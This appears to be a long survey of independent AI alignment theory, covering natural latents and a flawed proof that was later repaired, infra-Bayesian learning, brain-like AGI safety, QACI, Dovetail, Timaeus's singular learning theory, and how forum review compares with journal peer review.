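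Nate Soares of MIRI was harsher. He had hoped for a theory of this kind, and once questioned Wentworth for much of a journey that lasted about 36 hours. He liked Wentworth's intuitions but thought Wentworth regularly oversold his technical results. One result concerned an infinite collection of variables, where one variable at a time is repeatedly replaced with a fresh random value that fits all the others. The information that survives this process is the redundant information. Soares did not doubt the theorem, but he thought it did not help explain a concept such as "window", because the world contains only finitely many windows. He tried to find a finite version and gave up.

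Soares also objected that the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois result assumes a short summary exists, which was what he wanted explained. Wentworth agreed that this was a major gap. On another occasion, Wentworth argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. Alice would block a deal that costs her $1 and gives Bob $3, and Bob would block the reverse, although the two deals together would leave each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that capable traders would accept both deals or agree in advance to share the proceeds, and Wentworth immediately changed his mind.

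Later readers complained that the theory generalised from too few kinds of case. In 2025, one pointed out that every example in a post by Wentworth and Lorell involved repeated draws from one source, like rolls of a single die, and asked for an interesting example of another kind. One of the two replied instead with the definition of a natural latent, making a small mistake that a third reader corrected. Another reader disliked starting from familiar concepts such as dogs and working backwards, whereas thermodynamics began with puzzling observations about heat.

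### A bounty and a failed proof

After the reviews, Wentworth and Lorell rebuilt the theory around natural latents. They first used stochastic natural latents, which can contain irrelevant noise. On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists to a good approximation, a deterministic one exists to a comparable approximation.

They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. On 22 August they posted a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), and closed the bounty. The proof began by replacing the latent Λ with a resampled version, drawn at random using only X₂. With a die, this means looking at the second half of the rolls and picking one of the biases they make plausible. An observer can then learn as much about the new latent from X₂ as from all the rolls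 together. According to a lemma in an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), the other errors would grow at most ninefold.

In the rest of the proof, Wentworth and Lorell improved the resampled latent until no error could be reduced without increasing another. They showed that some of its values would then give identical predictions about one of the observations, and that merging these values would leave a deterministic latent. Readers congratulated them, and one who had worried that the research was making no progress on its core ideas called the proof a meaningful step. Another posted a summary after reading only the introductory recap.

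Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty as part of a Dovetail project, but the proof appeared just before they started, so they decided to study it and look for a tighter bound. Harwood and Gillen (2026) recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days verifying it. They reported it in mid-October, about eight weeks after the proof appeared.

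### The neglected term

The flaw was in the lemma about resampling. Wentworth and Lorell measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), which measures how much worse the distribution Q is than P at predicting data that follow P. KL divergence is awkward to work with, partly because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ.

They avoided this difficulty in two steps. They replaced Λ with a variable that usually takes a fixed, uninformative value and only occasionally equals Λ. This shrinks every error in the lemma by the same factor, so a bound that holds for tiny errors must hold for large ones too. They then expanded the divergence as a series in the difference between √P and √Q and kept only the second-order part:

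D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)²

The right-hand side is a squared distance in ordinary geometry. Wentworth and Lorell reached the distribution they wanted in three steps, each at most √ε long in suitable units, so the total distance was at most 3√ε and its square was at most 9ε.

The approximation works only if the ratio of P to Q is close to one. Shrinking the errors makes the probabilities small but doesn't bring their ratio closer to one. In Gillen's example, there are two outcomes, and the rarer one has probability zp under P and zq under Q, where z shrinks towards zero. The size of the third-order term relative to P depends on (√(zq) − √(zp))/√(zp) = √(q/p) − 1. Since z cancels, the term doesn't become negligible as z shrinks.

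For example, if p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the true divergence for small z is about 0.255z, while the approximation gives 0.2z. The approximation is about 21% too low however small z becomes. If q is much smaller, the true divergence can be many times the approximation.

Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample to the whole lemma, in which resampling multiplied the larger of the two original errors by more than 10. With Lorell's help, they found stronger counterexamples, some involving outcomes with probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰. They also showed that the factor could grow without limit, so no looser bound of the same kind would make the lemma true.

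Gillen found the first counterexample while looking for numerical evidence of a tighter bound. He was sure it was a rounding error and spent a full day trying to trace it in his code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and had also attributed them to computer error. Harwood and Gillen confirmed that the counterexample was real using software that calculates to any desired precision. An early reader of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* had been suspicious of the shrinking step, writing that it "feels like magic", but had not found an error in it.

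Wentworth and Lorell began checking the report at once and posted their progress below it. At first they thought the third-order term might be harmless, because the formula multiplies it by a shrinking probability. By their third update they were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The flaw did not affect their theorem about translating Alice's concepts into Bob's, which has a separate proof. Another reader had proved the same bound in a few lines, by a different method, as an exercise.

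### Partial repairs

Lorell repaired the lemma on 31 October by changing the measure of error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 is the average of P and Q. The square root of this divergence is a true distance for all distributions, so Lorell could add up the steps without a series expansion.

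Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the original redundancy errors and ε₃ the original mediation error. After resampling, one redundancy error is zero, the other is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)². All three are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃). If the original errors all equal ε, each new error is at most 9ε, the same factor as in the failed lemma.

A reader suggested that the KL divergence had caused trouble because the lemma's assumptions weight each outcome by its original probability, while its conclusion uses the probability after resampling. If an outcome has probability one in a million under P and one in a thousand under Q, then D(P‖Q) is about 0.001 but D(Q‖P) is about 0.006, and the gap grows without limit as the outcome becomes rarer under P. The Jensen–Shannon divergence weights outcomes by both distributions, but the rest of the theory used the KL divergence, and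 Lorell was not sure whether to switch.

Another reader had an AI model write programs to look for counterexamples to the new lemma. The programs found none, though the reader admitted not having read the code.

Harwood and Gillen kept working on the original conjecture. Harwood reported that there is always a deterministic latent whose error is at most the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁). This latent can be either a copy of one of the observations or a constant. If X₁ is a fair coin and X₂ matches it 90% of the time, a copy has an error of 0.47 bits and a constant has 0.53. If they match only 80% of the time, the constant is better, with an error of 0.28 bits compared with 0.72 for the copy.

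In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen gave a nearly complete proof of the conjecture for two fair coins with any degree of correlation. In that case, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Long searches over variables with three values found ratios of about 1.79. Harwood and Gillen took these results as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture but had no promising approach to a general proof.

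Harwood and Gillen had hoped to show that no stochastic latent can do much better than the smallest of those three quantities. A reader disproved this with two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with no error, although each of the three quantities equals k bits. They had also guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

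### The proof of August 2026

The new proof took seven months. Lorell posted it on 11 August 2026, and a note added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announces it. He had spent about a month getting leading AI models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The theorem covers any two observations with finitely many possible values, however many that is. There is a fixed number C such that for every joint distribution of X₁ and X₂, some deterministic function Γ of the observations satisfies

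I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total error of the deterministic latent and the right side is C times the total error of the stochastic one. This is the conjecture from the bounty, measured with the original KL divergence, and Lorell considers it stronger than the statement he and Wentworth first aimed at.

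Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the proof guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below 1.771 bits, which is useless for a concept that contains one bit. Readers used AI models to reduce C to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to 0.096 bits. Another reader showed that C cannot be smaller than about 1.948, slightly above the value that kept appearing in Lorell's tests. GPT-5.6 did most of the work on a version for any number of observations, in which C depends on that number.

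A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. One reader had written the same conjecture in Lean without AI help before Lorell's post, and connected Lorell's proof to that version. This is stronger verification than the 2025 proof received, but it did not make the argument easier to understand. Lorell called the proof unfit even for "impolite human company" and did not write it out in prose. He still wants a simpler one.

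In the same discussion, a reader wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent would have to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Claude Opus 5 quickly found a counterexample. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin, X₂ is an imperfect copy of it, and the stochastic latent reveals X₁ with a small probability λ and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates slightly better than a constant, and its redundancy error is proportional to λ. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well has a redundancy error at least 1/λ times as large, and this factor has no upper limit because λ can be arbitrarily small.

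The result may matter less than Wentworth and Lorell expected in 2025, when they thought nearly all their work on natural latents would build on it. One reader who had also spent heavily on trying to prove it with AI doubted that it was particularly important to the wider study of natural abstractions.

### Forum readers and journal referees

Nobody assigned these reviewers. Harwood and Gillen started because of the bounty and also wanted practice with the proofs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for Harwood's part. Soares had long been interested in the question, but he left his review unfinished for about a year before publishing it as it was. Wentworth's application to the Long-Term Future Fund prompted another public examination, *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, in which the person assessing the application questioned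 him.

This checking has been uneven. The 2023 reviewers never completed the proofs about redundant information, and Wentworth had written so much that they added a reading guide, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. Many of his posts have received only ordinary comments, and it is impossible to tell which posts anyone checked line by line. Critics also duplicate each other's work. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which came out of a fellowship funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, was essentially finished when its author learned of an earlier post that covered much of the same material.

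Journal referees miss many errors too. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* sent reviewers a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses, and on average the reviewers commented on two. In a similar experiment ten years later, reviewers found fewer than three of nine major errors in the first paper they received. Both experiments used medical papers. False theorems also survive in mathematics journals, though a gap in a proof may be easier to identify than a badly designed trial. Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a false theorem in 1991, another mathematician announced a counterexample in 1998, and Voevodsky accepted only in 2013 that the theorem was wrong.

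Eight weeks is fast by comparison, and few referees spend 20 hours on a paper. But one caught error isn't enough to estimate how often readers catch them, and nobody has measured this by planting errors in forum posts. The August proof was also unusually likely to attract a careful reader, because there was a prize for answering its question and it contained an exact factor of nine that anyone could test on a computer. Most of Wentworth's earlier claims had neither a prize nor such a number to attract readers, whereas a journal would at least have asked someone to read them.

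## What did other independent theorists produce?

Vanessa Kosoy's alignment theory is at least as abstract as Wentworth's, but some of it has gone through peer review. When AXRP interviewed her in 2021, she had more than 15 years of software engineering experience and was a research associate at MIRI. She now leads research at CORAL, one of the small groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025, and is a doctoral student at the Technion, an Israeli university. She describes her doctoral research and her CORAL work as the same, so she is only partly outside academia.

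### Kosoy and infra-Bayesianism

The goal of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems. According to Shallow Review's *Theory*, a catalogue of alignment research, the theory should also define what it means for two agents to be aligned. Kosoy hopes to use the theory to prove that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions.

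Most learning theory assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. This is unrealistic for an agent whose world contains other agents as complicated as itself. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give the example of two players in a game, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not belong to H itself, so if Alice adopts one, Bob's assumption about her may be false.

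Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by the worst of them. If Ψ is the set and f is the reward, the action's value is the smallest average reward that any distribution in the set gives:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* with a choice between two slot machines that each pay either 1 or nothing. Before every round, an unknown process sets the left machine's chance of paying between 30% and 70%, and the right machine's between 40% and 80%. An infra-Bayesian agent plays the right machine because its worst-case average is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the left.

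An ordinary Bayesian agent must first assign a probability to each combination of chances. If it is sure that the left machine pays 70% of the time and the right one 40%, it will play the left machine and may average only 0.3. But if it considers all the permitted combinations equally likely, it too will choose the right machine.

The infra-Bayesian agent stays with the right machine even if the left one has paid better so far, because an opponent could be luring it into a trap. It can still learn if it starts with several hypotheses. Suppose one of them is that the left machine always pays at least 60% of the time. If this is true, a good learning algorithm should eventually earn about as much as the hypothesis promises. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure the shortfall as regret:

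regret = T × (the best average reward the true hypothesis guarantees) − (the expected total reward)

Here T is the number of rounds. An agent that earns 5,900 over 10,000 rounds when it could have counted on 6,000 has a regret of 100, which is the square root of 10,000. If regret grows only as fast as √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved a bound of this kind for a large class of problems in which the hypotheses are linear constraints. Appel and Kosoy then reduced the bound's dependence on the number of dimensions from quadratic to linear. They also identified a quantity that largely determines which problems such an agent can learn at all, although their upper and lower bounds on regret still differ.

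Their algorithm makes its forecasts with an imaginary betting market, an idea that came partly from earlier research at MIRI. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market whenever the market's forecasts conflict with that hypothesis. The market chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever, and the forecasts can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis. But they might still be too optimistic. If the true hypothesis says only that a machine pays at least 0.7 on average, and it actually pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but doesn't contradict the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

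They also improved a bound for tasks with several steps, so that it grows as √T instead of T^(2/3), where T now counts attempts at the task. For a million attempts, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000. However, the new bound grows much faster with the number of situations, or states, that the agent may face. If we ignore constants and logarithms and put the rewards on the same scale, the new bound is better only when T is greater than S⁷A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means more than 40 million attempts.

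The algorithm also takes too long to run on large problems. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a special case of the linear problem in which an efficient algorithm keeps regret close to √T. They proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. They call the work a small step towards alignment, and it is still far from a guarantee about a real AI system.

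### Referees, readers and a first working agent

Appel and Kosoy's paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, one of the field's leading conferences. Kosoy also gets advice from specialists at her university. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), which is about learners whose hypotheses allow more than one correct answer, she thanks her supervisor, Shay Moran, for suggesting a related problem and a technique to imitate.

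Forum readers have commented less on the recent work. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page shows 62 comments on the introduction that Appel and Kosoy posted in 2020, while *New Paper*, the announcement of their 2025 paper, has four. In one of the four, a reader called the paper a major result and asked for a simpler explanation. The reader was told to read the paper, whose first 13 pages explain all the results.

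Aryal and colleagues, 14 participants in a research mentoring programme and their mentor, built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and presented it at a 2026 workshop. In their main test of learning, one slot machine pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also sometimes costs the player 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse possibility.

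| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the danger, but no better than one that was right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret. The method is therefore most useful when a catastrophe would be very damaging and nobody knows how likely one is. The agent handles only choices without lasting consequences, so these results don't show that infra-Bayesian planning works over several steps.

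CORAL remains small. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's request for funding for a third researcher, raised no money. In it, she reported that she and Appel had spent about $400,000 in a year.

### Byrnes and the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, produces explanations and problem statements instead of theorems. He asks how to make an AI safe if it learns and forms motives much as a human brain does. He publishes his answers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, mainly in a long series for readers who know neither neuroscience nor AI.

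In *Two subsystems*, the third part of the series, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each region learns from scratch. A region learns from scratch if it starts life without useful knowledge, like a neural network with random weights or an empty memory. The regions that do, including the cortex and cerebellum, form the Learning Subsystem, which is more than 90% of the brain (about 96% according to the Foresight Institute's summary of one of his talks). The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains specific evolved reflexes and drives.

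A baby, for example, doesn't know what a biscuit is, but the Steering Subsystem already treats a sweet taste as good. After a few biscuits, the Learning Subsystem can recognise one across the room and plan how to get it. The Steering Subsystem doesn't need a concept of a biscuit, because it can respond to signals from the tongue.

Kindness is much harder to explain, since no sense organ detects whether a friend is happy. The brain has to learn the concept of a friend's happiness, and evolution could not fix in advance which neurons would represent it. Yet most people care about their friends. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem are the ultimate source of this motive too, and wants to know how they produce it. The developers of a brain-like AI would face a similar problem when they wrote its reward function, the part of the program that scores how well things are going. They would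 have to make the AI care about something it had not yet learned to represent. Wentworth's plan for aiming an AI at a human concept has the same difficulty.

Byrnes can check his ideas against neuroscience, an option most alignment theorists lack. If the cortex runs one general learning method, it can grow by repeating similar units, while a region full of separate instincts should need many specialised kinds of cell. Recent maps of all the cells in the brain fit this prediction. They show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Some neuroscientists now explain the pattern by dividing the brain into learning and steering systems.

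This evidence is limited because the hypothalamus and brainstem also control hunger, temperature and breathing, and might need many cell types for those jobs even if Byrnes were wrong about motivation. A stronger test would trace a particular social motive to a circuit in the Steering Subsystem and show how that circuit recognises the right learned concept.

Neuroscience also can't show that future AI will resemble a brain. According to a summary of the January 2026 revision in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that language models still have large gaps in planning and carrying out long projects without supervision. Those gaps are closing quickly. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that by May 2026 the best AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. But researchers already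 train AI agents with explicit reward functions, so it matters what goals that training gives an AI, even if the comparison with the brain turns out to be poor.

Byrnes gets feedback from forum readers and from scientists who know the field. One reader argued that a suggestion about interpreting an AI's internal activity did not fit Byrnes's model, because that was not the Steering Subsystem's job. Byrnes agreed and revised the paragraph. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, praises Byrnes's "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. Its writer already held a similar view, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, so the praise is only modest support for the theory, but it shows that Byrnes has readers outside alignment.

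### Orthogonal's formal goal

In *Orthogonal* (2023), Tamsin Leake, who had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund at the time, announced a research group of the same name. The group wanted to write down a mathematically exact goal that would lead to a good world if a very powerful AI pursued it, and then design an AI that could take such a goal as input.

Even a simple goal is hard to state this way. A programmer who wants an AI to make diamonds has to define a diamond in terms of the laws of physics, and the definition has to remain valid under whatever new physics the AI discovers. In a discussion of *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, a member of the group called this a harder problem than alignment and proposed defining the goal in terms of computer files connected with a person instead. A file is an exact string of bits, so specifying one requires no theory of what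 human values or diamonds are.

The group's main proposal is QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. It works roughly as follows:

1. A person receives a question in a computer file, thinks about it for a fixed time, and saves an answer in another file.
2. A mathematical expression locates both files within a description of the physical world.
3. The expression then defines what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question.
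4. The AI's goal is whatever goal this hypothetical person would eventually write down.

The person can use an answer to pose the next question, so the hypothetical thinking could continue for many lifetimes. Nobody could calculate the result exactly, so the AI would have to estimate it. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson turned the idea into equations and said they believed most of the critical details were in place.

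One difficulty is that the expression has to pick out the files the person actually read or wrote, and the same strings of bits may occur elsewhere in the universe by chance or as copies. The plan also gives that person enormous power. Orthogonal acknowledged in a reply that if the person wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would make diamonds. Developers would still need an AI that accepts a formula as its goal, but current training methods shape a network's behaviour through examples and rewards.

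Orthogonal deliberately limited how widely it shared its work. Leake feared that some ideas could help people build dangerous AI sooner, and considered unlisted posts a reasonable default. The group mainly published on its own website and discussed the work on its own Discord server, according to *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of the research. The public feedback consists largely of readers' questions and the group's replies. A mathematician can use the equations to look for mistakes in the definition, but no experiment or proof has tested whether pursuing the goal would turn out well.

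It is unclear whether Orthogonal is still active. Leake's Alignment Forum profile still listed the role of head of research in March 2026, but the main posts about QACI date from 2022 and 2023.

### Dovetail's fellowships

Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, pays people to learn and then research agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they work. Altair's *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes the first round, which began with an advertisement in September 2024 and a $60,000 grant. Altair received 14 applications and chose three people, who joined a fourth from an earlier project. They earned $25 an hour, and by mid-February 2025 they had worked about 1,000 hours for $24,000.

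The group studies whether a successful agent must contain a model of its world. A thermostat keeps a room warm without such a model, but if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room further whenever the temperature drops. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to keep track of what its actions do.

Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes reveals an approximate causal model of its surroundings through its choices. An observer who knows the agent's goal can recover the model by noting exactly when the agent switches from one action to another. In a later version, the agent must complete a series of n smaller goals, and the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion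 to 1/√n. Santiago Cifuentes, who became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025, has been trying to extend such results.

The first fellowship produced four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two opinion pieces. It also led to a wiki where Altair set out the group's agenda. In *About this wiki*, Altair says a field without an agreed framework is difficult to present in a single sequence. Altair also tried to hire people to translate two older theorems about agents and their models into Lean, but dropped the idea because it would have cost too much.

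The fellowship produced no papers, mainly because there were no results to publish yet, according to Altair. The fellows spent most of the three months learning the subject. Each also had a separate project, which made it hard for them to help one another and for Altair to follow the details. Altair, who was seeking further grants, wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." Altair also thought the alignment community was mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues, and was open to the idea that aiming for papers would lead to more results.

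Dovetail has since grown. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* announced a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and said Altair and Alfred Harwood would lead four to six other people. Fellows could stay for up to a year after an initial ten weeks, which gave them more time to get past the introductory material. The group's most visible contribution is still Harwood and Jeremy Gillen's discovery of the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof.

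Dovetail was still active in 2026. In April the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) shared Dovetail's advertisement for another paid ten-week fellowship, open to strong mathematicians with no experience in AI safety. According to *Research Fellowship (2026)*, applications closed on 17 May.

### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Timaeus also started from abstract mathematics, but its researchers tested the theory on neural networks early and sent the results to machine learning conferences. *Announcing Timaeus* (2023) describes a remote organisation that would study singular learning theory and reach out to academics. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for statistical models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour, as in neural networks.

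Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the set of good weight settings shrinks as the allowed loss (the training error) falls. For example, two networks might each have only two weights, a and b, both between −1 and 1. If the first network's loss is a² + b², only a = b = 0 gives zero loss, whereas if the second's is a²b², every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 does.

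| Share of settings with a loss below | Loss a² + b² | Loss a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

When the threshold ε becomes 100 times stricter, the share falls 100-fold for a² + b² but only about sevenfold for a²b². In general, the share shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1 for a² + b² and 1/2 for a²b², where the share also has a logarithmic factor. The *local* learning coefficient measures the same thing around the solution that training has reached.

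When solutions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner gives more weight to those with a lower coefficient. If two such solutions have coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, the odds in favour of the first grow roughly as n^(λ₂ − λ₁), where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and coefficients of 1/2 and 1, the odds are about 100 to 1. This could help explain which of several possible algorithms a network learns, and so how it will behave in situations outside its training data.

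Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead make many small random changes to the weights near the trained solution w* and see how much the loss L rises on average. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the formula as

λ̂(w*) = nβ × (average L near w* − L(w*))

where β controls how strongly a higher loss counts against a random change. A separate setting keeps the changes close to w*. With n = 10,000 and the common choice β = 1/ln n, an average rise of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54.

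Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded Timaeus, and his colleagues tracked this estimate in a small language model with about 3 million weights. Its changes divided training into five stages, which ended at about 900, 6,500, 8,500, 17,000 and 50,000 steps. The model first learned which word fragments often follow each other, and then longer common phrases. During the third and fourth stages, it developed the parts that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. The estimate rose in the first two stages and fell in the third, while the loss kept falling, so the estimate gave information that the loss did not. The matching timing in this tiny model does not prove that the theory explains why these abilities appeared.

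Levine reports that later work using related methods has found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights. *Patterning* (2026) tried the reverse, changing the training data to influence which of several equally accurate algorithms a network learned.

The paper that introduced the local coefficient appeared at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, and a refined version at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Other researchers have since used the coefficient. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives limits on its size, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to networks that suddenly begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) uses it to work out which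 explanations learners settle on.

One of Wentworth's readers objected that the theory describes Bayesian learning and not the step-by-step training that developers use. Acceptance at conferences did not settle this objection, and Levine lists the connection between Bayesian learning and step-by-step training as an open problem. The theory also gives no reason to think that the solution with the lowest coefficient is the one the developers wanted, since a shortcut that fails outside training could have a lower coefficient than the intended behaviour.

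Timaeus was still recruiting in January 2026. Hoogland has since announced that Timaeus researchers are founding a larger organisation with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. They plan to combine theory with experiments, automate much of the research, and have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

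## How much of the work could outsiders find, read and use?

Timaeus sent its results to machine learning conferences early. ARC, Wentworth and Lorell, and Kosoy took longer to submit their main ideas for peer review. The table follows one line of work from each.

| Line of work | First public account | First paper | First peer review | What others can run or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic arguments (ARC) | The first paper | November 2022 | Two conference papers, 2025 | AlgZoo's small trained networks |
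| Natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell) | Forum post, December 2023 | March 2025 | The same paper, in workshop proceedings | Computer-checked proof, August 2026 |
| Infra-Bayesianism (Kosoy and Appel) | Forum posts, 2020 | 2024 | Conference on Learning Theory, 2025 | Working agent built by Aryal and colleagues, 2026 |

ARC published two conference papers, one on backdoors and one on rare outputs. The 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which started that line of work, appeared only as a preprint.

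Citation totals and post counts are poor guides to how much outsiders used this work. Christiano's *Publications* lists ARC's first two reports beside papers he wrote at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback. Researchers cite the OpenAI papers far more often, so his citation total is little help in judging how much they used ARC's work. Eric Neyman of ARC has 29 posts on LessWrong, but that count includes one that passes on a friend's message about American AI laws.

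Many citation indexes give little weight to web posts. Shallow Review's entry on ARC, *Heuristic explanations*, lists four outputs: two posts by Neyman, Matolcsi's criticism of the agenda, and one paper, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025), from the University of Texas at Austin. The paper takes its central question from one of Neyman's posts, but an index that counts only links between papers would not record that connection.

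### What readers found hard

A physicist who visited ARC for two weeks in late 2025 had known of the group since it was founded, but four years of its public writing had not drawn the physicist in. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, the physicist recalls that eliciting latent knowledge made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models, and that posts on LessWrong had not held their attention. A conversation at a physics workshop, a talk at Yale and an invitation to Berkeley did more to interest the physicist, who found ARC's problems "astonishingly concrete" and much of the daily work to be combinatorics at a whiteboard. This is one account by an invited guest, but the guest was the kind of reader ARC hopes to recruit.

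By contrast, a mathematician could follow ARC's 2022 paper without knowing anything about alignment, but it contained so little about alignment that forum readers might not see why it mattered. Jenner, who had no part in the work, summarised it for them in *ARC paper* (2022). The following year he was one of the three reviewers who wrote out Wentworth's proofs and added a guide to Wentworth's many posts.

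Private vocabulary is a problem even in Wentworth and Lorell's most careful paper. They coined the word "redund" for a latent that each observation determines by itself. They write their equations as Bayes nets, which statisticians know well, but warn that the diagrams rely on "subtleties which can be confusing". For example, a diagram with X between two copies of Λ means that X determines Λ. They use this notation because it makes approximation errors easy to add up, but a newcomer has to learn it before checking a proof.

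Some academics also consider alignment research sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and too ready to avoid its strongest critics, according to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) in *Proceedings of ILIAD*. Alignment researchers complain that academics work slowly, avoid the hard problems and cannot drop a failed approach. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, who organise conferences for both groups, find substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

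### Why the researchers accepted these costs

The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but they chose an online forum because they expected it to provide faster and more comprehensive review. Review is faster because a post appears at once, interested readers can reply within hours, and the writer can correct it the same day. Whether it is more comprehensive depends on who reads the post.

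Some researchers also want a place for ideas that aren't ready for peer review. In a comment on *An Alignment Journal*, the new journal's first announcement, one reader cited some work as too speculative and too unclearly explained to submit, but still hoped the journal would leave room for that kind of research.

Wentworth and Lorell had a technical reason for one of the choices that made their work hardest to read. They wrote their first paper about stochastic natural latents, though they knew deterministic ones would be easier to present cleanly, because they feared the deterministic version would cover too few real systems.

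### The ILIAD proceedings

That paper was for ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment that about 120 people attended in Berkeley in late August 2024. *Announcing ILIAD* lists Wentworth and Kosoy among the speakers, along with researchers from universities and AI companies. Tickets were free, and participants could propose and lead sessions.

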